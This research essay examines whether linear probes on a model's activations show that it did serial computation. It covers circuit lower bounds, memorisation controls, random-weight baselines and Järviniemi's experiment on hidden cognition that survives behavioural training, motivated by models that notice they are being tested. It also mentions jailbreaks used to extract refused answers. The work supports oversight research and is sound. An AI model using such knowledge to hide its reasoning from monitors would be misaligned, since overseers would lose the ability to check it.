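AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but on the whole the new results don't provide the proven bounds that the proposer's argument needs.

An argument by an OpenAI model implies that a Boolean circuit needs at least about n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a, to check whether a list contains any duplicates, a problem called element distinctness. Independent specialists have yet to verify the argument. The bound was an intermediate step in a paper on matrix multiplication, and outside researchers noticed its importance, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. For decades, every known lower bound for general circuits on problems of this kind had grown only in proportion to n, as Infobae's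 *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) explains. Even if the argument is correct, the bound applies only to the total number of gates. Element distinctness needs very little depth, since a circuit can compare all pairs at once and then check whether any of them match.

The same goes for the bound on the permanent, which OpenAI proved independently of Anthropic. Neither proof settles whether P equals NP (Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026).

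Bounds on depth have advanced much less. Chen and colleagues proved a lower bound of nearly n^2.5 gates for threshold circuits of depth 2. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) proves a lower bound of order n³/log¹² n on the number of connections, which holds even for circuits that are right only slightly more often than chance. Both proofs use functions chosen for the purpose, and Nag's bound applies only to sufficiently long inputs. For an input of 100 bits, n³/log¹² n is less than 1. These bounds don't rule out a shallow solution to a knapsack problem in a network with billions of connections.

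The proposer could rely on a conjecture, but it might turn out to be false. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes exponential time in the worst case. Hundreds of papers relied on this hypothesis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. In October 2026 an OpenAI model disproved it by finding a faster algorithm. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out that the algorithm doesn't run in polynomial time, so 3-SAT may well remain hard. But anyone who had used the hypothesis to set a minimum amount of work for a network would have had to withdraw the claim.

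Factoring, the proposer's own example, has also become a less certain one. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson described Google's new factoring algorithm as theoretically important but of no practical use for breaking encryption, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026). As of late November, nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA. Days later, the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, citing recent advances in cryptography. When thezvi reported the announcement in *AI #197*, it was still unclear what those advances were.

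Even if factoring is as hard as people have long assumed, it may be hard because it takes many operations in total rather than many serial steps. The smaller factor p of a 40-bit semiprime is below 2²⁰, and there are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰. A circuit can divide by all of them at once, and division is in TC⁰, so a few wide layers are enough. For a 2,048-bit number, the same method would need an impossible number of gates. No language model could factor a number that large by any publicly known method, so a probe that read p mod 3 for such a number would suggest a leak in the data or an unknown algorithm.

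### Answers stored in the weights

Training can also remove the need for depth. During training, a model may have seen a problem with its solution, or worked through similar ones, and stored the result in its weights. The serial work was then done before the experiment began, and at test time the model only has to recognise the problem and retrieve the answer. One feed-forward layer can do this with a hidden unit that responds only to that problem.

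Whether a model could have memorised the answers depends on the number of possible problems. Suppose a knapsack problem has three items, with whole-number weights and values from 1 to 5 and a weight limit from 1 to 15. There are 25³ × 15 = 234,375 such problems, few enough for a large model to memorise. With ten items and weights and values from 1 to 20, there are about 10²⁶ problems even with a fixed weight limit. No model can store them all, so a model that succeeds on randomly chosen new ones must do some computation.

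Even if there are too many possible problems to memorize, a model could have memorized the answers to the test problems if they come from a much smaller set, so textbook exercises are a poor choice. A model can also store parts of a solution, such as a multiplication table, and so need fewer serial steps. An estimate based on how many steps a person would take doesn't account for this, but a bound on D(f) does if it covers circuits with arbitrary stored constants, as the bounds for threshold circuits do.

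### Problems that would make the argument work

The ten-item knapsack is a poor test of serial work, though it could still show that the network does *some* computation that the probe can't. The proposer needs a problem on which shallow methods do no better than guessing for typical inputs, and which has far too many possible inputs to memorise. The problem also has to be small enough for the network to solve in one pass.

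Cryptographic hashing meets the first two conditions, as far as anyone knows. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (Domunco, Draguns and colleagues, 2026) builds threshold circuits for small versions of Keccak, the hash function behind the SHA-3 standard, and works out how the circuits grow. Each round of scrambling takes six layers. The standard uses 24 rounds, so hashing one block of text takes 6 × 24 + 2 = 146 layers.

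For longer texts, the number of layers needed depends heavily on how the hashes are arranged. If each block's hash feeds into the next, their formula gives about 150,000 layers for 1,024 blocks. If the circuit instead hashes the blocks separately and combines the results in pairs until one remains, it needs 1,616 layers, despite computing about twice as many hashes. These are the depths of particular circuits, and nobody has proved that shallower ones don't exist. A language model with 62 layers couldn't run the full function this way, and training probably wouldn't find even a reduced version.

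The word problem of A₅ is a better candidate. Thirty random permutations can form about 10⁵³ sequences, and a guess is right one time in 60. If the conjecture holds, no partial solution of fixed depth helps on long enough sequences. Nobody has proven a minimum depth for 30 permutations, so an experimenter would have to estimate one by training shallower networks on the same task. In He and colleagues' experiments, two-layer networks failed beyond about eight steps. A linear probe that reliably recovered the result of 30 permutations would be good evidence that the network had done several rounds of serial work, perhaps the five needed to combine 30 permutations in pairs.

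The refusal experiment could use this task in place of the knapsack. The Qwen3 models could hardly do it without written reasoning, so the experimenter would first have to fine-tune the model to answer in a single pass, as the proposer had planned to do for the knapsack. The experimenter would especially need to read the activations before the model writes anything, because Huang and colleagues proved that even a one-layer transformer can learn problems of this kind if it writes out each intermediate result.

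## What can be read without any learned problem-solving

A working probe doesn't show that the network has learned to solve a problem, even when the problem needs several layers. The proposer's inequality depends only on the number of layers, which is the same before and after training. If random layers are enough to make the answer readable, the network's depth can explain the probe's success without any learned method. The probe may also have fitted the labels by itself.

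### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

There are 2^N ways to label N examples with yes or no. In 1965 Thomas Cover, an information theorist, worked out how many of them a linear classifier can fit without a mistake. For N points in d dimensions, and a boundary that passes through the origin, the number is

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)],

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. A probe's bias lets the boundary move away from the origin, which is equivalent to adding one dimension.

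The points must be in general position, which means that every set of d or fewer points is linearly independent. Otherwise the classifier can fit fewer labellings (*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, 2026), and the exact number is harder to find, according to *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026).

Cover's derivation, which *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retells, adds the points one at a time. Every labelling that the classifier can fit on N points extends to at least one labelling of N + 1 points. It extends to two if some boundary that fits the old points passes exactly through the new one, because a slight shift then puts the new point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(N, d−1) labellings. Hence

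C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1),

and the formula follows in the same way as the entries of Pascal's triangle.

For example, two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, which allow 16 binary labellings. Counting the bias, d is 3, so a linear probe can fit 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of them. The two it can't fit are XOR and its opposite.

Dividing C(N, d) by 2^N gives the fraction of labellings that the probe can fit. This equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 4,096 activations and a bias, d is 4,097. It's impossible to get 4,097 heads in 999 tosses, so the probe can fit every labelling of 1,000 examples in general position, including random ones. It can fit half the labellings of 8,194 examples, but only about one in 10¹⁷ of the labellings of 9,000 examples.

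With 1,000 training examples, then, only accuracy on new examples counts.

### Memorising the parts of an example

Memorisation can still raise a probe's accuracy on new examples if they share parts with the training examples. In a knapsack problem with whole-number weights and values from 1 to 20, there are only 400 possible items. A probe could memorise which of them are usually worth packing, and this would help on new problems.

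Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure such memorisation. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the word and remembering its label. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

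| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task, but it greatly increased the probe's ability to memorise. The linear probe could also memorise a fair amount.

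Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible solution is to memorise each word's label.

Researchers still use the idea but adapt it to whatever a probe might memorise in their own data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the experimenters copied activations from a written chain of reasoning into another run of the model and used probes to predict whether the copying would succeed. Copying worked more often from early positions in the chain, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC difference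 of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The natural control for the knapsack experiment would be to assign each of the 400 items a fixed random label. A low probe score on these labels would show that the probe doesn't memorise items easily, but not that the network has learned anything about knapsacks.

### Networks with random weights

To test whether training the network matters, researchers can train the same probe on a network with the same architecture and random weights. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) reports such a test on SynFlowNet, a network that designs drug-like molecules by combining purchasable ingredients through known chemical reactions. The researchers trained linear probes to predict eleven chemical properties from SynFlowNet's activations on 32,054 molecules, and scored predictions of the numerical properties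 by R², the share of variance that a probe explains.

For drug-likeness, the score that SynFlowNet's training rewarded, R² was 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with the untrained one. The untrained network's R² was within 0.036 of the trained network's on every property, and slightly higher on molecular size.

These probes had passed the test for memorisation. With shuffled labels, the probes for yes-or-no properties had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.52, about chance. The probes recovered real information about the molecules, but it came from the input and the architecture. Every property was a fixed function of the molecular structure given to the network. The architecture combines information from neighbouring atoms whatever its weights, and this was apparently enough to make the properties readable.

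Training had certainly changed the network, because only the trained version could design good molecules, but the probes couldn't detect what it had learned. Although A S and colleagues used only one set of random weights, another set would be unlikely to turn a difference of 0.005 into an important one.

Untrained networks do much worse on other targets. In one study, Qwen3-32B acted as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop, calling software tools to look up users, orders and so on. One call depends on another if it uses a value the earlier call returned, such as a user's ID. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, trained linear probes to recognise these dependencies among 1,129 pairs of calls.

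| What the probe receives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained model's activations, with shuffled labels (average) | 0.491 |
| Untrained model's activations and the calls' positions | 0.738 |
| The calls' positions only | 0.792 |
| Positions, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |
| Trained model's activations and the calls' positions | 0.869 |

The positions are just five numbers, such as the number of calls between the pair. Adding the untrained model's activations to these made the predictions worse, probably because the probe fitted noise in thousands of irrelevant values.

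The probe scores 0.131 higher on the trained model than on the untrained one. But the untrained activations lowered the score, so the fairer baseline is positions alone, and the gain over that is about 0.077. The gain over the classifier that also sees tool names and overlapping text is only 0.039. Training did therefore contribute something the probe could read, but comparing with the untrained model makes that contribution look more than three times as large as comparing with the strictest baseline does.

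An untrained network can also be too weak a control because it has no learned word embeddings. It would probably have failed on Leung's sentences with new adjectives, even though no layer had to compute anything for them.

### Why random layers help

The XOR example shows how an unlearned layer can help a probe. Earlier, the network added a unit that computed exactly what the probe was missing. Now suppose that it adds a unit with arbitrary weights instead:

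h = ReLU(0.7a − 0.4b + 0.1).

| a | b | h | 20h − 11a + 5b − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The last column is a weighted sum that equals 3 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Nobody designed h for this. With the bias, a, b and h give the probe four dimensions, so by Cover's formula it can fit all 16 labellings of four points in general position. Some random units would be useless. For instance, a ReLU unit whose input is positive at all four points just outputs another weighted sum of a and b. But a layer with many random units will almost certainly contain a useful one.

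*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) applies a general version of this argument to probing. Each random unit computes a different nonlinear function of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of these functions can approximate any sufficiently smooth function. As the number of random units grows, the probability that the best linear readout's error is below any given positive threshold approaches 1, so in the limit a linear probe's success shows only that the layer is wide.

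One simulation tested how wide a network's layers must be for a linear probe to recover two hidden quantities. A fixed random function turned the quantities into 256 numbers, which a small ReLU network then processed. With about 100 units per layer, the probe could recover both quantities almost perfectly, even when the network's weights were random.

To tell such networks from trained ones, Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the probe and asked how much of the variance in the activations the two quantities explain. With 1,024 units, the ordinary probe had an R² of about 1 in every case, but the reverse score was:

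- about 0.2 for random weights,
- 0.78 for a network trained to make the quantities readable,
- 0.99 for a network trained in the same way with a penalty on large weights.

In the random network, the two quantities were readable but accounted for little of the activity.

Real networks have a fixed width, and their inputs are more complicated. The same study tested DINOv3, a vision model, using linear probes on a vector of 768 activations. The probes had to recover the positions of four people and two animals in cartoon scenes. The average R² was 0.88 with the trained model and 0.33 with random weights, so at this width, random layers were not enough for the probes to recover the positions accurately.

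The size of that gap is partly due to how the researchers trained the probes. They used the same penalty on large weights for both models, which disadvantaged the untrained one because its useful activations varied less. When they tuned the penalty, the untrained model's R² doubled to 0.66. The gap remained for the animals, which were small. Tuning the control less carefully than the main probe can easily exaggerate what the network has learned.

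The reverse score for DINOv3 was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for random weights. Training made the positions more prominent, but most of the variance still had other sources. The reverse score is useful for deciding whether a model organises its activity around a quantity, but less useful for deciding whether it has solved a problem. The solution to a ten-item knapsack problem is only ten bits, so a model could compute it correctly, store it in a tiny part of its activity, and still have a low reverse score.

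### Where random layers should fail

Random layers are good at approximating smooth functions, whose value changes little when the input changes a little. Parity, which is whether a bit string has an odd number of 1s, is far from smooth because changing any one bit reverses the answer.

We can work out how badly a network with no preference for a particular parity should do. For n bits there are 2^n parities, one for each subset of the bits. On random inputs they are uncorrelated with each other, so a limited number of activations can't capture many of them. Averaged over all the parities, a linear probe on d activations explains at most a share

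(d + 1) / 2^n

of the variance. With 4,096 activations and 30 bits, this is about four millionths. The limit applies to trained networks too, but training can select the one parity that the task requires. Random weights can't, except by luck. They also tend to do worse than this average on parities of many bits, because random units usually respond similarly to similar inputs.

A transformer with random weights may get around this if the task is the parity of the *whole* string. Its attention often averages over all tokens fairly evenly, so later layers may receive something close to the proportion of 1s. For 30 bits, that proportion has only 31 possible values, and random units might make the parity partly readable from it. An experimenter could avoid this problem by asking for the parity of a fixed subset of positions, or by using the word problem of A₅, where the result depends on the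 order of the permutations and not only on how often each one occurs.

By contrast, much of a knapsack problem is smooth, in that making an item slightly heavier or less valuable usually doesn't change whether it belongs in the bag. A linear probe on an untrained network might therefore classify individual items fairly well, and the experimenter would have to measure that baseline before attributing any of the trained network's score to training. Random layers should be least useful for close calls, where a small change in the numbers can change the answer.

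### XORs with no apparent purpose

A linear probe can also read features that a trained network has no obvious need for. In 2024 a researcher at Google DeepMind suggested that when a language model linearly represents two features, it also tends to represent their XOR. Another researcher's experiments supported this claim, although they were meant to refute it.

The experiments used statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", half prefixed with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The researcher trained linear probes on the layer 14 activations of Llama 2 13B at the final full stop. One probe had to detect whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. This combination seems useless for predicting text, yet the probe was almost perfect on held-out statements. A probe that detected only whether at least one condition was true would have scored about 75%.

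The result held in several variations. In one, random text ended with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed", and a probe could read the XOR of "true" and "banana".

If this happened with all features, linear probes should generalise very poorly. Suppose we train a probe to recognise true statements, and none of the training statements contains "not". Truth and the XOR of truth with "not" then have the same value on every example, so the probe uses both. When a statement does contain "not", the XOR has the opposite value from truth. If the two features are equally strong, they cancel and the probe can only guess.

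A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, though one trained without negations transferred less well to negated statements. A likely reason for the transfer is that the XORs are weaker than truth. If truth separates the examples by 2 units and the XOR separates them by 1, a probe that weights each direction by its separation gets 4 from truth and 1 from the XOR. Its margin is 4 + 1 = 5 in training and 4 − 1 = 3 when the XOR reverses, so it still gives the right answer. The activations partly supported this explanation, since "Alice" and "not" were visible among the three directions of greatest variation, but their XOR was visible only from about the sixth onwards.

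A model might represent such XORs purely by chance, because a wide network contains many combinations of features. To test this, the researcher shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices. "Alice" and "not" remained readable, but the probe's accuracy on their XOR no longer exceeded 75%. One commenter thought this was a poor test because a network with random weights wouldn't have the general-purpose representations that a trained one has.

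Another commenter passed random strings of 1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers. A linear probe could read the XOR of two inputs when the string contained many copies of each, but not when each appeared only once. With hundreds of different inputs, a random unit responds only slightly to any particular pair, and copies strengthen the response. Language models often hold the same information in many places, but perhaps not in enough places to explain the result.

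A third proposal relies on interference between features. Suppose that a model adds a vector v to its activations when feature a is present and a vector u when b is present. If both are present, the two computations disturb each other, perhaps because they share attention heads, and the sum is off by a small vector e. With a and b equal to 0 or 1, the activations are

a·v + b·u + ab·e.

The term ab is 1 only when both features are present, and a linear probe needs this term to compute XOR. If e is consistent and doesn't lie in the plane of v and u, the probe can read the XOR even though the model never computed it for any purpose.

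It's also possible that the XORs are a side effect of early layers computing many combinations in advance because later layers might need some of them. The researcher's favourite explanation, held without much confidence, was that the model has many useful features that each correlate slightly with "both", and that the probe adds up these weak signals. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

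Attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. With a different model and 100,000 product reviews, one commenter could read each feature with over 90% accuracy but the XOR with at most 75%, no better than a probe that detects whether at least one feature is present. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, accuracy on the XOR exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. These informal checks suggest that "arbitrary features" was too strong, and that the effect may be limited to conspicuous features in short, uniform texts.

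The number of activations also limits how many XORs linear probes can read. Combining two or more of n features gives about 2^n XORs. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that linear probes can read all of these correctly on every input only if there are at least about 2^(n/2) activations. Llama 2 13B has 5,120, so it can't make every XOR readable when there are more than 24 independent features. A model may well still represent many XORs of two features by accident.

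### Features that don't help with the next token

A feature that looks useless at one token may be there because it's useful elsewhere. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied features that the best possible prediction of the next token doesn't require. They identified three ways in which training can produce a feature at a given token:

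- Direct learning: the feature improves the prediction of the next token.
- Pre-caching: the feature improves predictions further on, because later tokens can retrieve it through attention.
- Circuit sharing: the feature is useful at other positions, and the model applies the same weights everywhere.

In one test, small transformers received ten random tokens followed by ten repetitions of whichever had been most common. The models kept track of the most common token during the random part, even though this didn't help them predict the next token there. When the researchers blocked either pre-caching or circuit sharing during training, probes for the most common token became less accurate, and accuracy fell most when they blocked both.

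They also trained a transformer on Othello. At any point in a game, the state of some squares doesn't affect which moves are legal. Linear probes read these squares less accurately than the others, but still better than chance. By tracking each training step, the researchers estimated that pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed to the representation of these squares, while direct learning contributed nothing measurable.

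Models also need pre-caching to predict language well. On simple children's stories, small models trained without it had an average loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary models (lower is better). But probes for grammatical features did about equally well on both, so the models could learn simple grammar without pre-caching.

Retraining a large model this way is too expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers instead removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features that acted almost entirely on one or the other were more likely to concern code and other formal text. This describes the finished model, so it's only indirect evidence about how training produced the features.

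### From computing to solving

If all its premises hold, the proposer's argument shows that the layers below the probe did the computation. When we say that a network solved a problem, we usually also mean that training gave it a method for problems of that kind. In the SynFlowNet probes, random layers did nearly everything for the readout that trained layers did, so layers can do much of the computation without having learned such a method. The XOR experiments show that even a computation that depends on training may be a by-product of something else.

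Both cases involve little depth, which limits how much they count against the proposer. One random or accidental combination is enough for an XOR. Combining 30 permutations in five rounds requires each round to produce results that the next round can use. Random weights have practically no chance of doing this, and interference between features gives no reason to expect it. So if a probe reliably reads the result, and the network couldn't have memorised it or reached it by a shallower route, a learned method is by far the best explanation.

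The proposed refusal experiment begins by fine-tuning a model that is initially poor at knapsack problems, so the experimenter can add another control by training a probe before that step. If this probe does as well as one trained after fine-tuning, it is probably reading something the model computes without being able to solve the problem, such as each item's value per kilogram. Only an improvement in the probe's performance during fine-tuning could reflect the new skill, so the experiment would have to test whether that improvement remains after the refusal training.

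If the solution does survive in a model that refuses, it would be useless for the next token in Rofin and colleagues' sense, because writing an apology doesn't require it. That wouldn't make its presence an accident. The model might still run a method it learned during fine-tuning, because the same weights process every knapsack problem and the refusal training created no pressure to remove them.

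## A direct test: a hidden decision tree in Llama 3

Later in 2024, Järviniemi's *An experiment on hidden cognition* followed the same stages as the knapsack proposal: teach a model something, train the visible behaviour away, and check whether a linear probe can still read the result. It used a decision tree instead of a knapsack, and an ordinary answer instead of a refusal. Järviniemi was concerned about models that notice facts about their situation, such as that someone is testing them, and act on those facts. Developers can train a model to behave the same way regardless of such facts, but the model might still track them.

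### The rule

The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. Each prompt listed facts about a user, such as age, gender and type of account, and then asked for a short description of one of about 2,000 topics. Järviniemi generated the facts at random and independently of each other. He trained the model to include the word "surprise", or a variant of it, for four kinds of user:

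- employed men with a doctorate,
- unemployed men who are married,
- women with a premium account and a secure connection,
- women without a premium account who are not 45 years old.

Everyone else got a normal description. The rule is a decision tree that splits first on gender, then on employment (for men) or account type (for women), and then on one more fact. The model saw only examples, not a statement of the rule.

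Järviniemi chose such an odd rule because a probe's success is hard to interpret. He argued that a probe was unlikely to be very accurate on something so complicated and specific unless the model was doing related computation. He had first tried more complicated trees, some with numerical cut-offs, but couldn't train the model to follow them accurately.

### What the probes found

The first round of fine-tuning used 100,000 examples, half of which met the rule. It used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. In the second round, the model trained only on normal descriptions, whatever the user was like. At each stage, Järviniemi trained probes on 1,000 examples and tested them on 500.

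| Stage | Does the model write "surprise" when the rule applies? | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 as released | not trained to | 74% (layer 24) |
| After the first round | almost always | 100% (first at layer 13) |
| After about 200 normal examples | almost never | about 90% (layer 16) |
| After 10,000 normal examples | almost never | about 85% (layer 13) |

The probes had no bias term, which probably cost them little, because any activation that is nearly constant across prompts can serve as one.

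After the first round, the model broke the rule on 57 of 4,096 new prompts, and in 56 of them it wrote "surprise" when it shouldn't have. A probe with the same error rate would have made about seven mistakes on 500 examples, but the layer 13 probe made none. The model therefore probably made most of its errors after evaluating the tree, perhaps because some topics make the word "surprising" more likely.

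Järviniemi had hoped the probes would stay at 100% in the second round, which he would have taken as unambiguous evidence that the training had not removed the computation. He found the actual result, 90%, hard to interpret. Probes for individual facts and branches of the tree gave messy results, which he didn't publish. He concluded that training the behaviour away does not undo the earlier training, and that the internal traces last longer than the behaviour. Beyond that, he called the experiment "a quite uninformative experiment with weak experiment design".

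He also pointed out that he had planted the behaviour, whereas the most worrying cases are those where a model develops it without anyone intending it. The results might also differ for a larger model, or for one whose weights were all retrained.

### What the separate facts give away

The 74% from the original model may look like a sign that it already knew something about the tree, but it doesn't require any such knowledge. From the probabilities that Järviniemi gives for each fact, we can work out how often the rule applies among 48 typical users:

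| Users | Rule applies | Rule doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| 12 employed men | 3 | 9 |
| 12 unemployed men | 4 | 8 |
| 12 women with premium accounts | 6 | 6 |
| 12 women without premium accounts | 8 | 4 |
| All 48 | 21 | 27 |

The rule applies to 14 of the 24 women but only 7 of the 24 men. Suppose a probe reads only gender, and answers yes for women and no for men. It is right for 14 of the 21 users who meet the rule and 17 of the 27 who don't. Järviniemi balanced the data so that each group made up half, which gives an accuracy of

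½ × (14/21 + 17/27) = 64.8%.

Gender was easy to read, since a separate probe for it reached 100% at several layers.

A probe that also uses the other facts can do much better without combining any of them. Write each fact as 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't, and let the probe answer yes when

2 × secure + non-premium + not 45 − 4 × male > 1.5.

This rule predicts no for every man. Among women, its only mistakes are yes predictions for 45-year-olds with a secure connection and no premium account, who are 2 of the 48 users. It is right for 14 of the 21 users whose correct answer is yes and 25 of the 27 whose correct answer is no, which gives 79.6% accuracy on the balanced data. Small weights on employment, education and marriage can add about two percentage points.

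The original model's 74% is below this, so we don't need to suppose that the model was combining facts in any way related to the tree. The probe's thousands of weights were fitted to only 1,000 examples, and probably weren't the best possible. Järviniemi thought that more examples and tuning would have raised the accuracy a little.

### Specific but shallow

No weighted sum of the facts can get the whole tree right. Take four women:

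| Account | Connection | Age | Rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| premium | secure | 45 | yes |
| non-premium | not secure | not 45 | yes |
| premium | not secure | not 45 | no |
| non-premium | secure | 45 | no |

In both the first pair of women and the last pair, exactly one woman has a premium account, exactly one has a secure connection and exactly one is 45. The two pairs therefore have the same total score whatever the weights, so the probe fails for the same reason as with XOR.

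One hidden layer is enough to solve the problem. The rule applies to exactly four kinds of user, and nobody can be of two kinds at once. A threshold unit can detect each kind:

- male + employed + doctorate > 2.5
- male + unemployed + married > 2.5
- female + premium + secure > 2.5
- female + non-premium + not 45 > 2.5

A linear probe then adds the four outputs and predicts yes if the total is above 0.5. Attention first has to bring the facts together at the token where the probe reads, so two of the model's 32 layers might be enough for the whole computation.

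The same construction works for any decision tree over yes-or-no facts. Each path to a "yes" becomes one unit, and all the units work in parallel. A tree twenty questions deep therefore needs no more layers than one three questions deep, although a tree with many paths needs a wide layer.

So the perfect score at layer 13 shows, by the proposer's inequality, only that the network supplied one layer of threshold units. The rise from 74% to 100% during fine-tuning is better evidence that the model had learned the rule, because training is very unlikely to have produced an unrelated feature that matched this tree on all 500 test examples. Järviniemi was right that using an odd rule helps to exclude coincidence, but such a rule can still require little serial computation.

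### What 90% could mean

After the second round, all four units might remain, but with weaker or noisier outputs. The error rate would then be similar for every kind of user, and the model would still be evaluating the whole tree.

The model might instead have lost one unit and kept the other three intact. If the probe's output were no for every unemployed married man and it made no other mistakes, its accuracy would be 90.5%, because these men make up 4/42 of the balanced data. Losing only the unit for women with premium accounts and secure connections would give 85.7%, close to the accuracy after 10,000 examples.

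This second explanation has a complication, which is that a good linear probe could replace the missing unit. Suppose that the unit for unemployed married men is gone but the probe can still read the separate facts. It can then answer yes when

5 × (sum of the other three units) + male + unemployed + married > 2.5,

which is correct for every user. One missing conjunction is exactly what the probe's own step can supply. Losing a unit would therefore lower the accuracy only if some of the facts had also become harder to read, or if 1,000 examples were too few to find these weights.

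A third possibility is that much of the remaining accuracy comes from the separate facts. The first round of training could have made the relevant facts more prominent in the activations, because the task required them. A probe would then come closer to the roughly 80% that a weighted sum of the facts can reach, even if every conjunction had disappeared. After 10,000 examples, accuracy was only about 80% at layer 16. At layer 13 it was about 85%, which is well above the original model's 74% but not far above the weighted sum's limit. The 90% accuracy after 200 examples is better evidence that some conjunctions survived, at least for a while.

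Overall accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but accuracy for each kind of user might. A test set of 500 would contain about 48 unemployed married men. If the probe got nearly all of them wrong and nearly everyone else right, it would be missing one branch of the decision tree. Järviniemi published his data and model checkpoints, so other researchers could check this.

Researchers could also train a probe for a decoy tree that the model never learned. For example, the decoy could test employment for women and account type for men, with everything else the same as in the real tree. Employment and account type are independent of each other and of the other facts, and each splits the users in half. Once the data are rebalanced, the best weighted sum of facts therefore does equally well on both trees. If probes on the retrained model scored 85% on both, they would show no trace specific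 to the real tree. If they scored 85% on the real tree but 75% on the decoy, the ten-point gap would need an explanation that involved the real tree.

### Medians and other refused answers

Järviniemi's brief test of refusals, in which a model declined to find a median because the user had a harmful plan, raises a similar problem. His example was the list 23, 15, 33, 30, 25, 21, 28, whose median and mean are both 25.

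Järviniemi took the similar accuracies to suggest that the model was still completing the task when it refused. But a probe that read the list's average instead of its median might also do about equally well whether or not the model refused, even if the model found the median only when it was going to answer. The average is a weighted sum, and it is usually close to the median. To test whether the probe was reading the average, an experimenter could use lists whose median and average are far apart, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 50, 60 and 90.

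There is stronger evidence that refused *information* can remain readable. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, to get numerical estimates that three models normally refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in a given occupation. They then gave the models the harmless text "This document describes" followed by the name of the occupation, and trained linear probes to predict the jailbroken answers from the activations. For the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between predictions and answers was around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some.

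Some probes trained on the models' base versions, which had no refusal training, worked about as well on the versions that refuse, so the later training probably left much of the information where it was. But associating an occupation with a stereotype takes little serial computation, and the models had probably learned the association from their training text. We therefore can't conclude from this result whether a model that refuses would still carry out a long calculation.

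The training method also matters. Järviniemi expected probes to do badly after RMU, an unlearning method that directly changes a model's internal activations rather than only its answers. He noted that tests in the paper introducing RMU had shown this.

### Later experiments

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow decision trees over ten named fields, in settings such as buying a car or choosing a film. They drew a new tree for each model so that their results wouldn't depend on one particular rule. The trees used between one and four questions, and some had numerical cut-offs. They didn't add a second stage of training to remove the behaviour.

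Instead, Zhong and colleagues tested which interpretability methods help work out a model's rule. In one analysis, they examined what determined the score each method gave a field. For the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into scores for possible next tokens, which field it was explained 47% of the variance, and whether the field was part of the model's rule explained only another 2%. For the best method, which traces how each field influences the decision, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens is a linear readout, but it isn't trained for a particular target, so a trained probe might have found the decision. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a readout of a retrained model would mostly reflect the fields.

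*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment closer to Järviniemi's second round. The experimenters trained models to generate sequences using a set of rules, then fine-tuned them on sequences that avoided half of those rules. The models quickly stopped using the omitted rules, but a probe's score for the corresponding representations stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. This supports Järviniemi's conclusion that internal traces outlast behaviour, although his probes had lost about ten points by the time the behaviour disappeared.

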